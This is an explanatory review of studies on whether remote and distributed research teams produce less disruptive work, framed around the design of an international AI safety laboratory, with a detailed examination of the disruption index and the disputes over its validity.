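# Evidence on the Productivity of Remote and Geographically Distributed Research Teams

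## What is a distributed research team, and how is its output measured?

An international laboratory for frontier safety research, meaning research on how to make the most capable AI systems safe, would have to decide early where its people work. It could put all its researchers on a single campus or use a hub-and-spoke design, with one main site and several smaller ones, perhaps in the countries that fund it. The choice depends partly on politics, recruitment, and whether research teams spread over several places do worse work than teams in one place, a question social scientists have studied for decades.

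Such a laboratory would test new AI models for dangerous abilities, study how the models work inside (interpretability) and develop training methods that make them behave as their makers intend. It would publish much of this work for every country to use. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), competing countries have a reason to fund it together because some safety advances give nobody much of an edge, and Boeing and Airbus already share safety information for the same reason. Proposals for the laboratory's structure differ. *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, proposes a single "talent hub" in Europe, while an essay from Chatham House, the London policy institute, allows that AI safety may need more distributed initiatives.

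### Arrangements behind the word "remote"

People use "remote" for several different ways of working, and evidence on one often does not apply to the others. Some staff work from home full time and visit an office a few times a year, if their employer has one. Hybrid staff split the week between an office and home, so colleagues can still meet every week if they choose the same days. A distributed team has members in two or more places, but all of them may work in offices, such as six people in London and four in Toronto. A multi-site organisation has several sites, but each of its teams may work together at one of them. A team whose members all work in one place is an onsite team, however many sites its employer has.

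Distributed teams and multi-site organisations are easy to confuse. A hypothetical laboratory has 200 researchers in 20 teams of ten, with 120 people at a main site and 40 at each of two smaller ones. If twelve whole teams work at the main site and four at each smaller site, the laboratory has no distributed teams. If every team instead has six people at the main site and two at each smaller one, all 20 teams are distributed, and only 17 of the 45 pairs of colleagues in each team share a site. The headcount at each site is the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell whether the teams are distributed.

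So a finding that distributed teams do worse applies directly to the mixed laboratory, but it applies to the laboratory with whole teams only to the extent that those teams depend on one another. Researchers on a single campus can also belong to distributed teams, for example by writing a paper with a professor on another continent.

Studies also define onsite and distributed teams differently. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022) compares the teams behind 20 million journal articles and 4 million patents, and counts a team as onsite when all its members are in the same city. A paper by one author at the University of Pittsburgh and another at Carnegie Mellon University counts as onsite, because both universities are in Pittsburgh. If the second author were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology instead, the team would be distributed, with 916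 km between its members. The data come from the institutions that authors list on their papers and don't record who worked from home, so two neighbours who wrote a whole paper over video calls would count as an onsite team.

Patents have the opposite problem, because patent records list where inventors live. Two engineers who share an office but live in neighbouring towns count as a distributed team. This may partly explain why 75% of the patents in the study come from distributed teams, compared with 32% of the papers, and why 70% of those distributed patent teams have an average distance of 200 km or less between members.

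Under a yes-or-no rule, a team counts as distributed if even one member is elsewhere. As a check, Lin and colleagues also computed a colocation index, the chance that two team members picked at random are in the same place. The index would be 17 out of 45, or 0.38, for the invented mixed teams above, and 0.8 for a team with nine people together and one abroad. A manager would think of these as very different teams, but the yes-or-no rule classes both as distributed.

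### What counts as output

The simplest measure is a count of papers. It is easy to calculate and hard to dispute, but it gives a landmark paper the same weight as a minor one and rewards teams for splitting one result into three papers. Papers come out months or years after the work, and some work is never published, which matters for a safety laboratory that may have to keep the details of a dangerous-capability test private. The count also depends on which publications are included. Lin and colleagues used only journal articles and excluded about 4.8 million conference papers because citation habits may differ between the two. That is a sensible precaution, but AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences.

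Citation counts, the number of later papers that refer to a work, give some idea of how much other people use it, but not of how they use it. Leibel and Bornmann (2023), in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?*, recount Funk and Owen-Smith's 2017 objection that citation counts cannot separate new things that are valuable because they reinforce the status quo from new things that are valuable because they challenge it. Contacts probably increase citations too, since a team with members in three cities has colleagues in three cities who have heard of its work. The choice of measure can reverse a result. In Lin and colleagues' data, the average number of citations within five years rises with the distance between authors, while the share of papers they class as disruptive falls.

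Counting new projects measures how often teams start research. If distance makes it harder to begin a collaboration than to finish one, the number of new projects could fall for years before the number of papers does. One weakness of this measure is that many projects fail or were poor ideas to begin with. Another is that researchers usually have to report new projects themselves, and they differ on when a conversation has become a project.

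The amount of code written is the fastest measure of output. Software companies automatically record every change an engineer makes, so an analyst can compare a team's output the month before a move with its output the month after. But a long change may be worse than a short one. And an hour that a senior engineer spends explaining a design to a newcomer doesn't add to the senior engineer's count, and it adds to the newcomer's only much later, if at all. A team that stops teaching can therefore look more productive for a while.

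### The disruption index

Funk and Owen-Smith built the disruption index for patents, and other researchers soon applied it to scientific papers. It uses only citations to distinguish work that opens a new line of research from work that extends an old one. The reasoning is that when a paper replaces the work it built on, later authors will cite the paper and stop citing the older work. When a paper extends that work, later authors will tend to cite both.

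To score a paper, an analyst sorts later papers into three groups. Call *i* the number that cite the work but none of its references, *j* the number that cite the work and at least one of its references, and *k* the number that cite at least one of the references but not the work itself. Then

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

Suppose five later papers cite only the work, two cite both the work and its references, and three cite only the references. The score is (5 − 2) / (5 + 2 + 3) = 0.3.

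The index runs from −1 to 1. A paper scores 1 if every later paper in the count cites it and ignores its references, and −1 if every one cites it alongside its references. The *k* papers measure how much later work draws on the older literature without citing the new paper, and a large *k* pulls the score towards zero. In the example, raising *k* from 3 to 293 while keeping the other counts at five and two lowers the score from 0.3 to 0.01. Since almost every paper cites at least one very well-known work, *k* is often large, and *Do disruption index indicators measure what they propose to measure?* (2019) reports that many papers end up with very small scores that are hard to tell apart. Lin and colleagues put Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA at 0.96, in the top 1%, and the 2001 human genome paper at −0.017, which is close to zero but in the bottom 6%.

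With scores bunched like this, averages are not very informative, and Lin and colleagues mostly report the share of papers that score above zero. That share counts a paper at 0.01 the same as a paper at 0.96. The score also doesn't measure how much influence a paper has, as *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) shows with a paper that only three others ever cite. If two of them cite the paper alone and one cites it with its references, the score is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33, which is higher than in the example above.

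The index also takes years to reflect recent changes in how people work. Analysts commonly count only citations from the first five years after publication, as *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) does, so a paper from 2023 has no complete score until 2028. Specialists dispute whether the index measures breakthroughs at all.

### Why a gap need not come from distance

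If distributed teams score lower than onsite teams on one of these measures, distance may be the cause, or the people and projects in distributed teams may have been different from the start, which statisticians call selection. If a laboratory lets researchers join a project from another city only when the project is a routine follow-up that needs little discussion, its distributed teams will produce fewer breakthroughs even if distance does no harm. Selection can also hide the harm done by distance. If a laboratory lets only its best researchers move away, its distributed teams may look excellent. Some selection is clearly present in the citation data. Authors in Lin and colleagues' distributed teams have been publishing for longer than authors in onsite teams (11.8 years against 9.6 on average), and their teams more often mix disciplines (35.6% against 28.9%).

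One remedy is author fixed effects, a statistical method that compares the same person's papers with each other. In an invented example, Ana writes 20 papers in onsite teams, of which 10 are disruptive, and 10 in distributed teams, of which 5 are. Ben writes 10 in onsite teams, of which 2 are disruptive, and 20 in distributed teams, of which 4 are. Across both researchers, 40% of the onsite papers are disruptive, compared with 30% of the distributed ones. But half of Ana's papers and a fifth of Ben's are disruptive in both kinds of team. The ten-point gap exists only because Ana, who writes disruptive papers more often, also works onsite more often. Author fixed effects would reduce it to zero.

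The method removes stable differences between people, but not differences between one person's projects. If Ana takes her half-formed ideas to a colleague down the corridor and her well-defined follow-ups to a colleague abroad, her papers with the two colleagues will show a gap that distance may not have caused.

Difference-in-differences is a method for separating the effect of an event from everything else that happened around the same time. It compares the change in a group affected by the event with the change in a group affected less or not at all. Say a laboratory has two sites, and a flood closes the north site's building for a year, so its staff work from home. The north site's output falls from 50 papers to 42, while the south site, which stays open, goes from 40 to 38. The difference-in-differences estimate is a loss of 6 papers, because the north lost 8 but the south's drop of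 2 suggests that the north would have lost about 2 anyway. Looking only at the north site would put the loss at 8, and comparing the two sites only during the flood year would show the people at home ahead by 42 to 38.

This comparison assumes that, without the flood, the two sites would have changed in parallel. Several years of data from before the flood make that easier to check, while a short window makes it easy to mistake an older trend for an effect of the flood. Larrègue and Gingras make a similar criticism of a comparison of American and British papers around 1994, when the United States ended mandatory retirement. The original analysts concluded that the change led American scientists to cite older work. Larrègue and Gingras reply that the difference was about 0.3 years, was statistically significant in only two of the years studied, and came from a ten-year window too short to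 show that the age of cited references has been rising for a century.

### Tacit and codified knowledge

These methods can establish that a remote penalty exists, meaning the amount by which distributed teams fall short of onsite teams on a stated measure. They do not explain why the penalty exists when documents and video calls cost almost nothing. The usual explanation relies on the idea of tacit knowledge, which goes back to Michael Polanyi's book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down and that people mostly pass on by working together. Codified knowledge has already been put into words, formulas or code. A bread recipe is codified, while the baker's sense of when the dough has been kneaded enough is tacit.

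An AI safety laboratory would have plenty of both codified and tacit knowledge. The questions, scripts and logs from a test of an AI model are codified, and a colleague in another country can use them the same afternoon. It is much harder to share by email the judgement needed to tell whether an odd answer from the model deserves a week's attention or is only a bug in the script. New researchers tend to learn this judgement by sitting near someone who has it and watching what they ignore.

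Lin and colleagues argue that onsite teams gradually lose their advantage as a project goes on. At the start, an idea is hard to put into words, so knowledge is mostly tacit and collaboration at a distance is difficult. Later the idea settles and more of it is written down. If they are right, distance should do the most harm while a team is choosing its question and designing the research, and little once it is running experiments and analysing data. A laboratory could then have the team work together in person early on and worry less about distance later.

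Researchers can't observe tacit knowledge directly, so they need a proxy. Lin and colleagues used the tasks listed in 89,575 papers from four journals that publish author contribution statements. They classed conceiving the research and writing the paper as conceptual work, and performing experiments and analysing data as technical work, which they took to involve more codified knowledge. The proxy is imprecise, because keeping a large training run going through failures may require far more unwritten know-how than drafting a paper's introduction, yet it counts as technical work.

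## Do distributed teams produce fewer breakthroughs?

Distributed teams produce fewer breakthroughs on average, though the size of the gap depends on which teams one compares. Lin and colleagues (*Nature*, November 2023) studied papers from 1960 to 2020 and US patent applications from 1976 to 2020, and counted a work as disruptive if its disruption index was above zero. Of the papers by teams in a single city, 28% were disruptive, compared with 22% for teams whose members were on average more than 600 km apart. For patents, the corresponding shares were 67% and 55%.

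These results are drops of 6 and 12 percentage points in the share of works with a disruption score above zero, or about a fifth in relative terms for both papers and patents. *Disruptive Discoveries More Likely between Scientists Who Meet Face to Face*, a news article in the American Physical Society's magazine *Physics*, instead describes them as drops of 6% and 12% in the score itself.

Over the same period, the average distance between co-authors grew from under 100 km to nearly 1,000 km, and the share of papers with authors more than 2,500 km apart rose from 2% to 15%. Lin and colleagues suggest that this growing distance is one reason why science does not seem to be producing more big ideas, even though it has more researchers and better communications.

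Distance reduces both in-person meetings and the overlap between working days. To separate these effects, Lin and colleagues divided distributed teams into those within one time zone and those across several. The disruptive share of papers was 28% for teams in one city, 24% for distributed teams within a time zone and 22% for teams across time zones. The figures for patents were 67%, 61% and 55%. So two thirds of the drop for papers, and half of the drop for patents, appears in distributed teams that share a time zone. Time differences may not explain the rest either, because teams that cross time zones are usually further apart as well.

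### What is left after the controls

These are raw comparisons, and distributed teams differ from onsite teams in more than distance. Lin and colleagues therefore used regression to estimate the gap while holding other characteristics equal, adding those characteristics step by step. The table gives the remaining gap in percentage points.

| Held equal | Gap for papers | Gap for patents |
|---|---|---|
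| Nothing | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| Team size | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| Also period (before or after 2000) | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Also field | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| Also the person (author fixed effects) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Also career age, mix of disciplines and weak ties | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The gap for papers starts at 4.8 points and not 6 because the regression covers every distributed team, including those in neighbouring cities.

Distributed teams are larger than onsite teams, averaging 5.2 authors against 4.3 by the end of the period, and each additional author is associated with a chance of disruption about 1.4 points lower. Controlling for team size narrows the gap in disruption between distributed and onsite teams by one point. It is unclear, however, whether large teams really do less disruptive work. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) finds that large teams cite more references,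 which mechanically lowers the disruption index. Lin and colleagues control for the number of authors but not for the number of references.

The period control removes another 1.2 points. Papers from after 2000 are about ten points less likely to be disruptive than earlier ones, whoever wrote them, and distributed teams wrote a larger share of the recent papers. Without this control, part of this general decline would be attributed to distance. Field makes almost no difference for papers, but it does for patents.

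Adding author fixed effects narrows the gap from 2.6 points to 1.5, so over 40% of it came from differences in who works in distributed teams. Lin and colleagues suggest that less disruptive researchers may end up at more marginal universities, where they have more to gain from partners elsewhere. For patents, the same step narrows the gap from 5.8 points to 0.5, so the fall from 67% to 55% mostly reflects differences between inventors.

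The last step is harder to interpret. It adds controls for the team's average career age, whether its members come from different disciplines, and whether it includes a weak tie, meaning two people who share few collaborators. The gap for papers falls from 1.5 to 0.9 points, but the sample also shrinks from 45 million records (one for each author of each paper) to under 14 million, because Lin and colleagues worked out disciplines and ties only for scientists with at least three papers, more than half of them in one field. Members of distributed teams are 2.2 years further into their careers on average, and each year is associated with a 0.08-point lower chance of disruption, so career age explains less than 0.2 points of the gap. The other two controls should slightly widen the gap, since distributed teams have more mixed disciplines and more weak ties, and both are associated with more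 disruption. By this rough estimate, most of the fall comes from the change of sample. The 0.9-point gap may therefore describe established specialists, and the 1.5-point gap researchers in general.

After all controls, Lin and colleagues estimated the chance of a disruptive paper at 20.4% for onsite teams and 19.5% for teams more than 600 km apart. Out of 200 papers, that is about 41 disruptive ones for onsite teams and 39 for distant teams. The sociologist Harry Collins of Cardiff University told the Science Media Centre that even the difference before controls, 28% against 22%, was "embarrassingly small" and not one to act on. Lin and colleagues concluded instead that managers should give projects aimed at disruption to onsite teams and incremental projects to distributed ones.

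The same regression helps show how far to rely on that advice. One more author is associated with a loss of 1.5 points, more than the whole remote penalty of 0.9 points, while a mix of disciplines is associated with a gain of 1.1 points. If these figures reflected cause and effect, a team of biologists that added a chemist in a second city instead of another local biologist would gain about as much from the mix of disciplines as it lost from distance. Distance also can't explain much of the general slowdown. Even if every team had switched from onsite to distributed in 2000, the remote penalty would be small compared with the 7.6-point gap between earlier and later papers, with everything else in the table held equal.

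Still, the penalty does not seem to be due to the choice of dataset or the missing control for references. *Knowledge Independence Breeds Disruption but Limits Recognition* (Yu, Rahwan and Jia, 2025) analysed 9.9 million papers from another database, Web of Science, and controlled for the number of references as well as team size, field and year. Greater distance between authors still went with less disruption, though the effect was again small. On a scale that makes the variables comparable, the coefficient for distance was −0.023, close to that for the number of references (−0.021).

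The strongest factor, about twelve times as large, was what Yu and colleagues call knowledge independence, the extent to which the works a paper cites do not cite one another. Onsite teams draw on unconnected works more often, and the link between distance and disruption weakens when Yu and colleagues control for this. Perhaps people in different cities find it easier to agree on a single well-connected literature than to combine two separate ones. If so, distance reduces disruption partly by lowering knowledge independence, and controlling for knowledge independence understates the penalty.

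### Who comes up with the idea

Lin and colleagues' explanation is that distributed teams divide the work differently. They used author contribution statements, two thirds of them from *PLOS ONE* and the rest from *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*, to compare the roles of 21,373 scientists who had published with both onsite and distributed teams. These scientists helped conceive the research in 63% of cases when working onsite and 51% when working in a distributed team. They helped write the paper in 60% of cases onsite and 49% in distributed teams, but performed experiments about equally often (42% and 43%).

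Team size again accounts for much of this drop. Nine in ten members of a two-person team help to conceive the research, compared with about four in ten members of a ten-person team. When Lin and colleagues control for team size, field, period and the individual researcher, the drop shrinks from 12 percentage points to 5.4. That is still much larger than the gap in disruption, and the measure of who conceives the research doesn't depend on citations.

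However, the division between ideas and execution is less neat than they suggest. They class data analysis as technical work, which by their account distributed members should do at least as often, but the chance of helping with it fell from 58% to 50%. A simpler explanation may be that people in distributed teams take part in fewer stages of a project, except for experiments.

A stricter comparison looks at 15,294 pairs of researchers who published together both in one city and at a distance. The chance that both helped to conceive the research was 33.5% onsite and 28.3% at a distance. With team size, field and period held equal, the difference shrinks to 2.0 percentage points. Lingfei Wu, the study's senior author, told Physics that people who move away "switch from being the brains of the project to being the muscle". A common case is a doctoral student who graduates and takes a job elsewhere.

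That example also suggests another explanation, which is a change in career stage. A new graduate has their own projects to start and old ones to finish for a former supervisor, and would probably contribute fewer ideas to the supervisor's papers even after moving only across the street. Comparing a pair with itself does not separate the effect of distance from the effect of a career stage that changes at the same time.

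The gap in joint conception between onsite and distributed teams was largest when two authors differed most in seniority, which Lin and colleagues measured by citations. In onsite teams, two authors conceived the research together about 34% of the time, however unequal their citation counts. In distributed teams the figure was 33% for two authors with equal counts, but it fell to 23% when one had ten thousand times as many citations as the other. If that holds elsewhere, a small site staffed mainly by junior researchers who work with senior people at a main site would lose more from distance than a small site with its own senior researchers. Lin and colleagues warn that the onsite figure may partly reflect students who work alongside their own supervisors.

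Researchers disagree about how often people must meet to avoid this loss. Jürgen Renn, a historian of science at the Max Planck Institute in Berlin, told the Science Media Centre that brainstorming needs a trust that comes only from proximity. Collins agrees that meeting face to face is vital but thinks that workshops and conferences can be enough. The roughly 1,250 scientists whose detection of gravitational waves led to a Nobel Prize worked all over the world and for many years met a few times a year.

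### What the data leave out

Lin and colleagues also compared teams without using the disruption index. They counted papers that introduced a new scientific concept, such as "time-evolving block decimation", a method in physics, and patents that introduced a new technology code, meaning a new category in the patent classification. Onsite teams introduced a new concept in 0.40% of their papers and distributed teams in 0.32%, a relative gap of a fifth, which is about as large as the raw gap in the index. For new technology codes the figures were 3.33% and 3.22%, a relative gap of only 3%. Neither comparison includes author fixed effects or the other controls. Since these shrink the gap in the index so much, they might well shrink the gaps in concepts and codes too.

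Besides leaving out conference papers, the sample excludes any paper with an author who lists both a university and a company, a common arrangement in AI research. Lin and colleagues started with 87 million journal articles and kept the 58 million with at least two authors, then the 22 million that gave an institution for every author, and finally the 20 million on which each author gave only one institution.

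The institution listed on a paper can also mislead about where its author works. Two people checked 131 links between authors and places and found one mistake, in which the database had the right institution but the wrong branch. A laboratory with three sites under one name could produce many such mistakes. If its London and Toronto staff listed only the laboratory's name, a database might put them in the same city, and a paper they wrote together would count as onsite work. The data are therefore weakest for hub-and-spoke laboratories.

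### Following teams that split

Author fixed effects compare one person's work in different teams. *Disrupting Science* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022), an Oxford working paper, instead compares each team with itself before and after its members move apart. Carl Benedikt Frey is an author of both studies, and both use papers from Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of publications. *Disrupting Science* defines a team as exactly the same set of authors, so a group that gains or loses one person counts as a new team. A team is onsite if all its members list the same institution, and its work in a given year is disruptive if its average disruption score is in the top 10% of the whole sample.

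The gap in disruptive work shrinks with controls, much like the one in the table. Without controls, 12.2% of onsite teams' yearly output is disruptive, compared with 6.9% for distributed teams, a gap of 5.3 points. Comparing teams in the same field and year reduces the gap to 2.0 points, on a base of about 10%. Comparing each team with itself reduces it to 0.6 points.

The best-known figure from this work is 2 points, which Chen and colleagues present as the loss when a team splits, both in the paper's introduction and in their VoxEU column, *Disrupting science*. But that figure comes from comparing different teams, some onsite and some distributed. When the same team switches, the average loss is 0.6 points. Year-by-year estimates give some support for a larger long-run loss. Disruption is 0.9 points lower in the year of the split, shows no clear loss in the next two years, and is 2.1 points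 lower in the third year and 2.7 in the fourth. But few teams with an unchanged list of authors publish together for that long, and the fourth-year estimate has a standard error of 1.3 points, so the true loss in that year could be anywhere from near zero to about 5 points.

Teams that later split showed no unusual trend in disruption beforehand, as a difference-in-differences comparison requires, and earlier disruptive work did not predict a split. However, team age appears to explain part of the penalty. Teams become less disruptive by 0.9 points for each year they publish together, and older teams are more likely to have split. When Chen and colleagues hold the length of the collaboration equal, the penalty falls from 0.6 to 0.4 points. They describe this as similar in size, but it is a third smaller.

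They also try a logit model, which suits yes-or-no outcomes better, but misread its coefficient of −0.152 as a loss of 15 percentage points. A logit coefficient measures a change in the logarithm of the odds. For a team with a 10% chance of disruptive work, −0.152 lowers the chance to about 8.7%.

Results for particular fields matter more to an AI laboratory than the overall average. Computer science supplies only 3.3% of the sample, so the average mostly describes biology, chemistry and medicine. When Chen and colleagues restrict the data to mathematics, computer science and engineering, the within-team penalty is 1.1 points, nearly twice the overall figure. They chose these fields because the work doesn't depend on clinical trials, so papers are published sooner and the institutions listed on them are more likely to be where the research was done. The larger penalty may come from better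 data, from something about these fields, or from both.

Citations rise with distance in Lin and colleagues' data, but Chen and colleagues found that the same team receives about 6% fewer citations after it splits across locations. Both findings can be true if researchers who form distant partnerships are already well known.

The two studies otherwise agree more closely than their headlines suggest. Lin and colleagues found a penalty of 0.9 points after controls, which is 4.4% of the onsite rate. Chen and colleagues found a penalty of 0.6 points, about 6% of their onsite rate, which falls to 0.4 points, or about 4%, after adjusting for the team's age. Much of the difference in points comes from the studies' different thresholds, since about a quarter of papers score above zero and only a tenth can be in the top 10%.

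The two studies also define onsite teams differently. Lin and colleagues count a team from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon as onsite, while Chen and colleagues count it as distributed. Chen and colleagues class 42% of their yearly team records as distributed, and Lin and colleagues class 32% of papers that way. If most of the difference comes from partners in the same city, perhaps a quarter of Chen and colleagues' distributed teams are in a single city. Including them should make the penalty look smaller than it would be for teams in different cities.

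The studies also measure slightly different things. Chen and colleagues' 0.6 figure includes only the 13% of their teams that published in more than one year. Members of these teams had already worked together, and most of the teams that changed went from onsite to distributed, so they had time to build trust and shared habits before they separated. Lin and colleagues' figure also covers teams that never worked in the same place. One might expect those teams to do worse, so it is a little surprising that the relative penalties are so close.

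### Is the penalty shrinking?

The studies do disagree here. With controls, Lin and colleagues estimate that the penalty for papers was 1.3 points up to 2000 and 0.8 points afterwards. In their raw data the penalty appears to grow after 2000, but they attribute this to teams getting larger over the same years. Part of the decline in the controlled estimate is arithmetic, because onsite papers from after 2000 were 7.7 points less likely to be disruptive than earlier ones, so a penalty of the same relative size would be fewer points. For patents, the penalty went from 0.6 to 0.9 points, a change too small to distinguish from no change.

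In Chen and colleagues' data, distributed teams were less disruptive than onsite teams in every period up to 2010. In the 2010s they were slightly more disruptive, but the difference was not statistically significant. After 2015 they were significantly more disruptive.

Chen and colleagues credit better tools. Zoom and Google Drive arrived in 2012, Slack in 2013 and Microsoft Teams in 2017. To test this explanation, they compared teams in countries with more and less broadband. The penalty is 1.0 point where nobody has broadband and shrinks by 1.6 points for each subscription per person, although the 1.6 estimate is imprecise. The best-connected team in the data had 0.62 subscriptions per person, and at that level the estimated penalty is almost zero. By these estimates, broadband could explain why the penalty disappeared, but not why distributed teams pulled ahead.

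A second proposed mechanism is that someone who moves to a better university picks up ideas and contacts there, and good tools let the old team share them. After 2010, teams that became distributed as their average university ranking improved gained 2.8 points relative to the earlier pattern. However, the regression has no separate term for all distributed teams after 2010, so the gain may reflect the general reversal rather than the better university.

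The reversal also depends on the newest papers, which had the least time to collect citations. A paper from 2018 had only two or three years before the data ended. Chen and colleagues compare papers from the same field and year, which removes the general effect of a paper's age, but this doesn't solve the problem if distributed teams collect early citations differently, for example because members in several cities tell more people about the work at once.

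Lin and colleagues' figures, which cover the same years, fit poorly with a full reversal. If half of the papers published after 2000 came out after 2010, and the penalty was zero by then, the penalty in the 2000s would have to be about 1.6 points to give the post-2000 average of 0.8. That is higher than the 1.3 points before 2000, so email and the web would have increased the penalty for ten years before video calls and shared documents eliminated it. This is possible, but a gradual decline to a small penalty is more plausible. Lin and colleagues could check by splitting their data by decade, using the city-based definition and counting citations over the same number of years for every paper.

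## Does the disruption index measure breakthroughs?

Most of the evidence that distributed teams produce fewer breakthroughs comes from the disruption index. Critics argue that the score changes when a database is missing a paper's references or when authors write longer reference lists, neither of which has anything to do with new ideas. If these problems affect distributed teams more than onsite ones, the finding that distributed teams produce fewer breakthroughs is in doubt.

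### Papers with no recorded references

Suppose ten later papers cite a work. Four cite it without any of its references (*i*), six cite it with at least one of them (*j*), and another 20 papers cite only its references (*k*). The work's score is (4 − 6) / (4 + 6 + 20), or −0.07. If the database is missing the work's reference list, *j* and *k* are both zero because no later paper can be matched to those references. All ten citing papers then count toward *i*, and the score becomes 10/10 = 1, the highest possible. A work with a missing reference list and only one citation would also score 1.

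Missing reference lists can also create a false trend. Suppose a database lacks the references of 10% of cited papers from 1950 and 1% of those from 2010, so those papers score 1, while all other papers in both years average 0.01. The average score then falls by about four fifths, from 0.109 for 1950 to 0.020 for 2010, although the research was equally disruptive in both years.

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, one of the index's inventors, reported an even larger fall in *Nature*. Average scores dropped by around 90% between 1945 and 2010, according to Curry and Waltman's *Disruption eruption* (2026). In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) traced the fall to records without references. The 2023 study's averages included 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1, which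 a bug in the plotting software had hidden from its histograms. When Holst and colleagues removed these works, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

Holst and colleagues also used SciSciNet, an open database in which 97% of the papers scoring 1 had no recorded references. They checked the original documents for a random sample of works without recorded references and found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did have references.

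*Nature* published the critique and the original team's reply on 12 August 2026. An earlier version of that reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025), excluded every paper without references from the critics' database. Disruptiveness still fell by 15.53 percentile points between 1945 and 2010, slightly more than the shift towards citing older papers (13.21 points). It then applied the critics' regression, which has a separate term for works without references, to the 2023 data. Scores fell by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. The fall for papers is nearly as large as the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131).

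Park and colleagues also challenge the critics' data. A fifth of the sample they could check consisted of non-research items, including editorials, obituaries, book reviews and 456 *For Dummies* guides, which by their nature have no references. Such items fell from 40% of the sample to 8% between 1945 and 2010, enough to explain why records without references became rarer. Of the 100 papers whose originals the critics opened, 48 are also in Web of Science, the database behind the 2023 result. Web of Science has the references for 45 of those, and the 2023 study had left out the other three. So the 93% figure doesn't describe the papers in the original study. The patent sample is harder to dismiss, because both sides took patents from the same source, although Park and colleagues object to that analysis too.

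The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. The critics called artefacts "the hidden drivers" of the decline in their preprint, but the title of their *Nature* paper, according to their university, VUB, is *Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption*. Records without references probably explain much, but not all, of the original decline. The size of the remaining decline is hard to judge from percentiles, because scores cluster so tightly around zero that a tiny change can move a paper past millions of others.

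Curry and Waltman, who study research itself, think the exchange in *Nature* has not settled the matter. Holst and colleagues have since posted another reply on GitHub. Park and colleagues could not share the data under their Web of Science licence. According to The Economist, Holst says his team reconstructed how the 2023 study used the database, while Funk says Holst's team did this improperly.

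### Longer reference lists

Even with a perfect database, longer reference lists would be a problem for the index. The average *Nature* article had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that this growth drags scores towards zero. Suppose 35 later papers cite a paper without its references and 25 cite it with them. If the paper has ten references, and 20 other papers cite each of them, then *k* is 200 and the score is 10/260, or 0.04. With 50 equally popular references, *k* is 1,000 and the score is 10/1,060, or 0.01, even though later papers cite the paper itself in exactly the same way.

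Petersen and colleagues tested this on 18,644 articles that *PNAS* published between 2011 and 2015. Authors could choose a longer online-only format, which *PNAS* reviewed in the same way as the standard one. The longer articles averaged 57 references, compared with 41 for the standard articles, but had similar numbers of authors and citations. Their disruption scores were slightly closer to zero, and the difference in references accounted for all of the gap. In a simulated literature, scores stopped falling and began to rise once the researchers held the length of reference lists constant.

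Long reference lists can also turn a positive score negative. Suppose each of a paper's references has a 2% chance of appearing in any later paper that cites it. With ten references, about 18 of every 100 citing papers will also cite at least one of them, so *i* is 82 and *j* is 18. With 50 references, about 64 will, so *i* is 36 and *j* is 64. Real citations aren't independent, but the direction of the effect should hold. Petersen and colleagues credit the distance study by Lin, Frey and Wu with avoiding the *k* problem, because it uses only whether a score is above zero, but long reference lists can change that result too.

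In the dispute over missing references, Holst and colleagues shuffled the citation network at random, keeping each paper's number of references and citations, and found that average scores fell almost as much as in the real network. Park and colleagues reply that a similar fall is expected because shuffling hardly changes *k*. When they leave *k* out of the formula, scores still fall in the real network but stay flat in the shuffled one. But their explanation of the similar fall implies that growth in *k* lowers average scores even when citations are random, which is Petersen's complaint. The flat scores are also weak evidence because, as Petersen and colleagues point out, random citations almost never fall into *j*, so without *k* nearly every paper in a shuffled network should score close to 1 in any year.

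### How much the method matters

Researchers have studied the index's link with team size more thoroughly than its link with distance. Lingfei Wu, the distance study's senior author, led a 2019 study that found small teams do more disruptive work. Petersen and colleagues found a slight effect in the opposite direction after controlling for citation and reference counts. Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tried to reconcile the two findings by running every combination of the disputed methodological choices on the same 108,322 papers, all with complete reference records.

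Of the 320 regressions, 222 showed a statistically significant loss of disruption as teams grew, and 38 showed a significant gain. The choices that mattered most were whether to use author fixed effects, whether to control for citations, and how many references a citing paper must share with the original paper to count in *j*. The index usually requires one. A stricter version requires five, so that a single courtesy citation isn't enough, and it has done at least as well in validation studies.

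Leibel and Bornmann then dropped the analytical choices they thought they could not defend, such as counting citations for only five years. In 58 of the 60 remaining regressions, disruption fell significantly as teams grew, but always by less than 2% of a standard deviation per added member. On the average estimate, a team of seven scores about 5% of a standard deviation below a team of two, while a highly disruptive author and a typical one differ by 30%. The team-size effect is robust but too small to matter much, and the distance effect may well be similar.

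The length of the citation window also affects the measured effect of distance. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, report that small teams' papers take longer to collect citations, and that the advantage of small teams reappears when the window reaches about ten years. Onsite teams are smaller on average, so a short window may understate the remote penalty, which is one more reason to doubt the reversal that Chen and colleagues found in papers published after 2015.

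### Displacement instead of breakthrough

Lin, Li and Wu defend the index, but for a narrower purpose than finding breakthroughs. The score equals (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j*), which shows whether later authors cite the paper without its references, divided by a factor that grows with *k*. In a sample of 1,000 papers, the most-cited reference received 40% of all citations to the references. So *k* mostly reflects how often one earlier work is cited, and a paper gets a high score only by competing with that work for citations. The median paper's most-cited reference has 119 times as many citations as the paper itself, which is why most scores are so close to zero.

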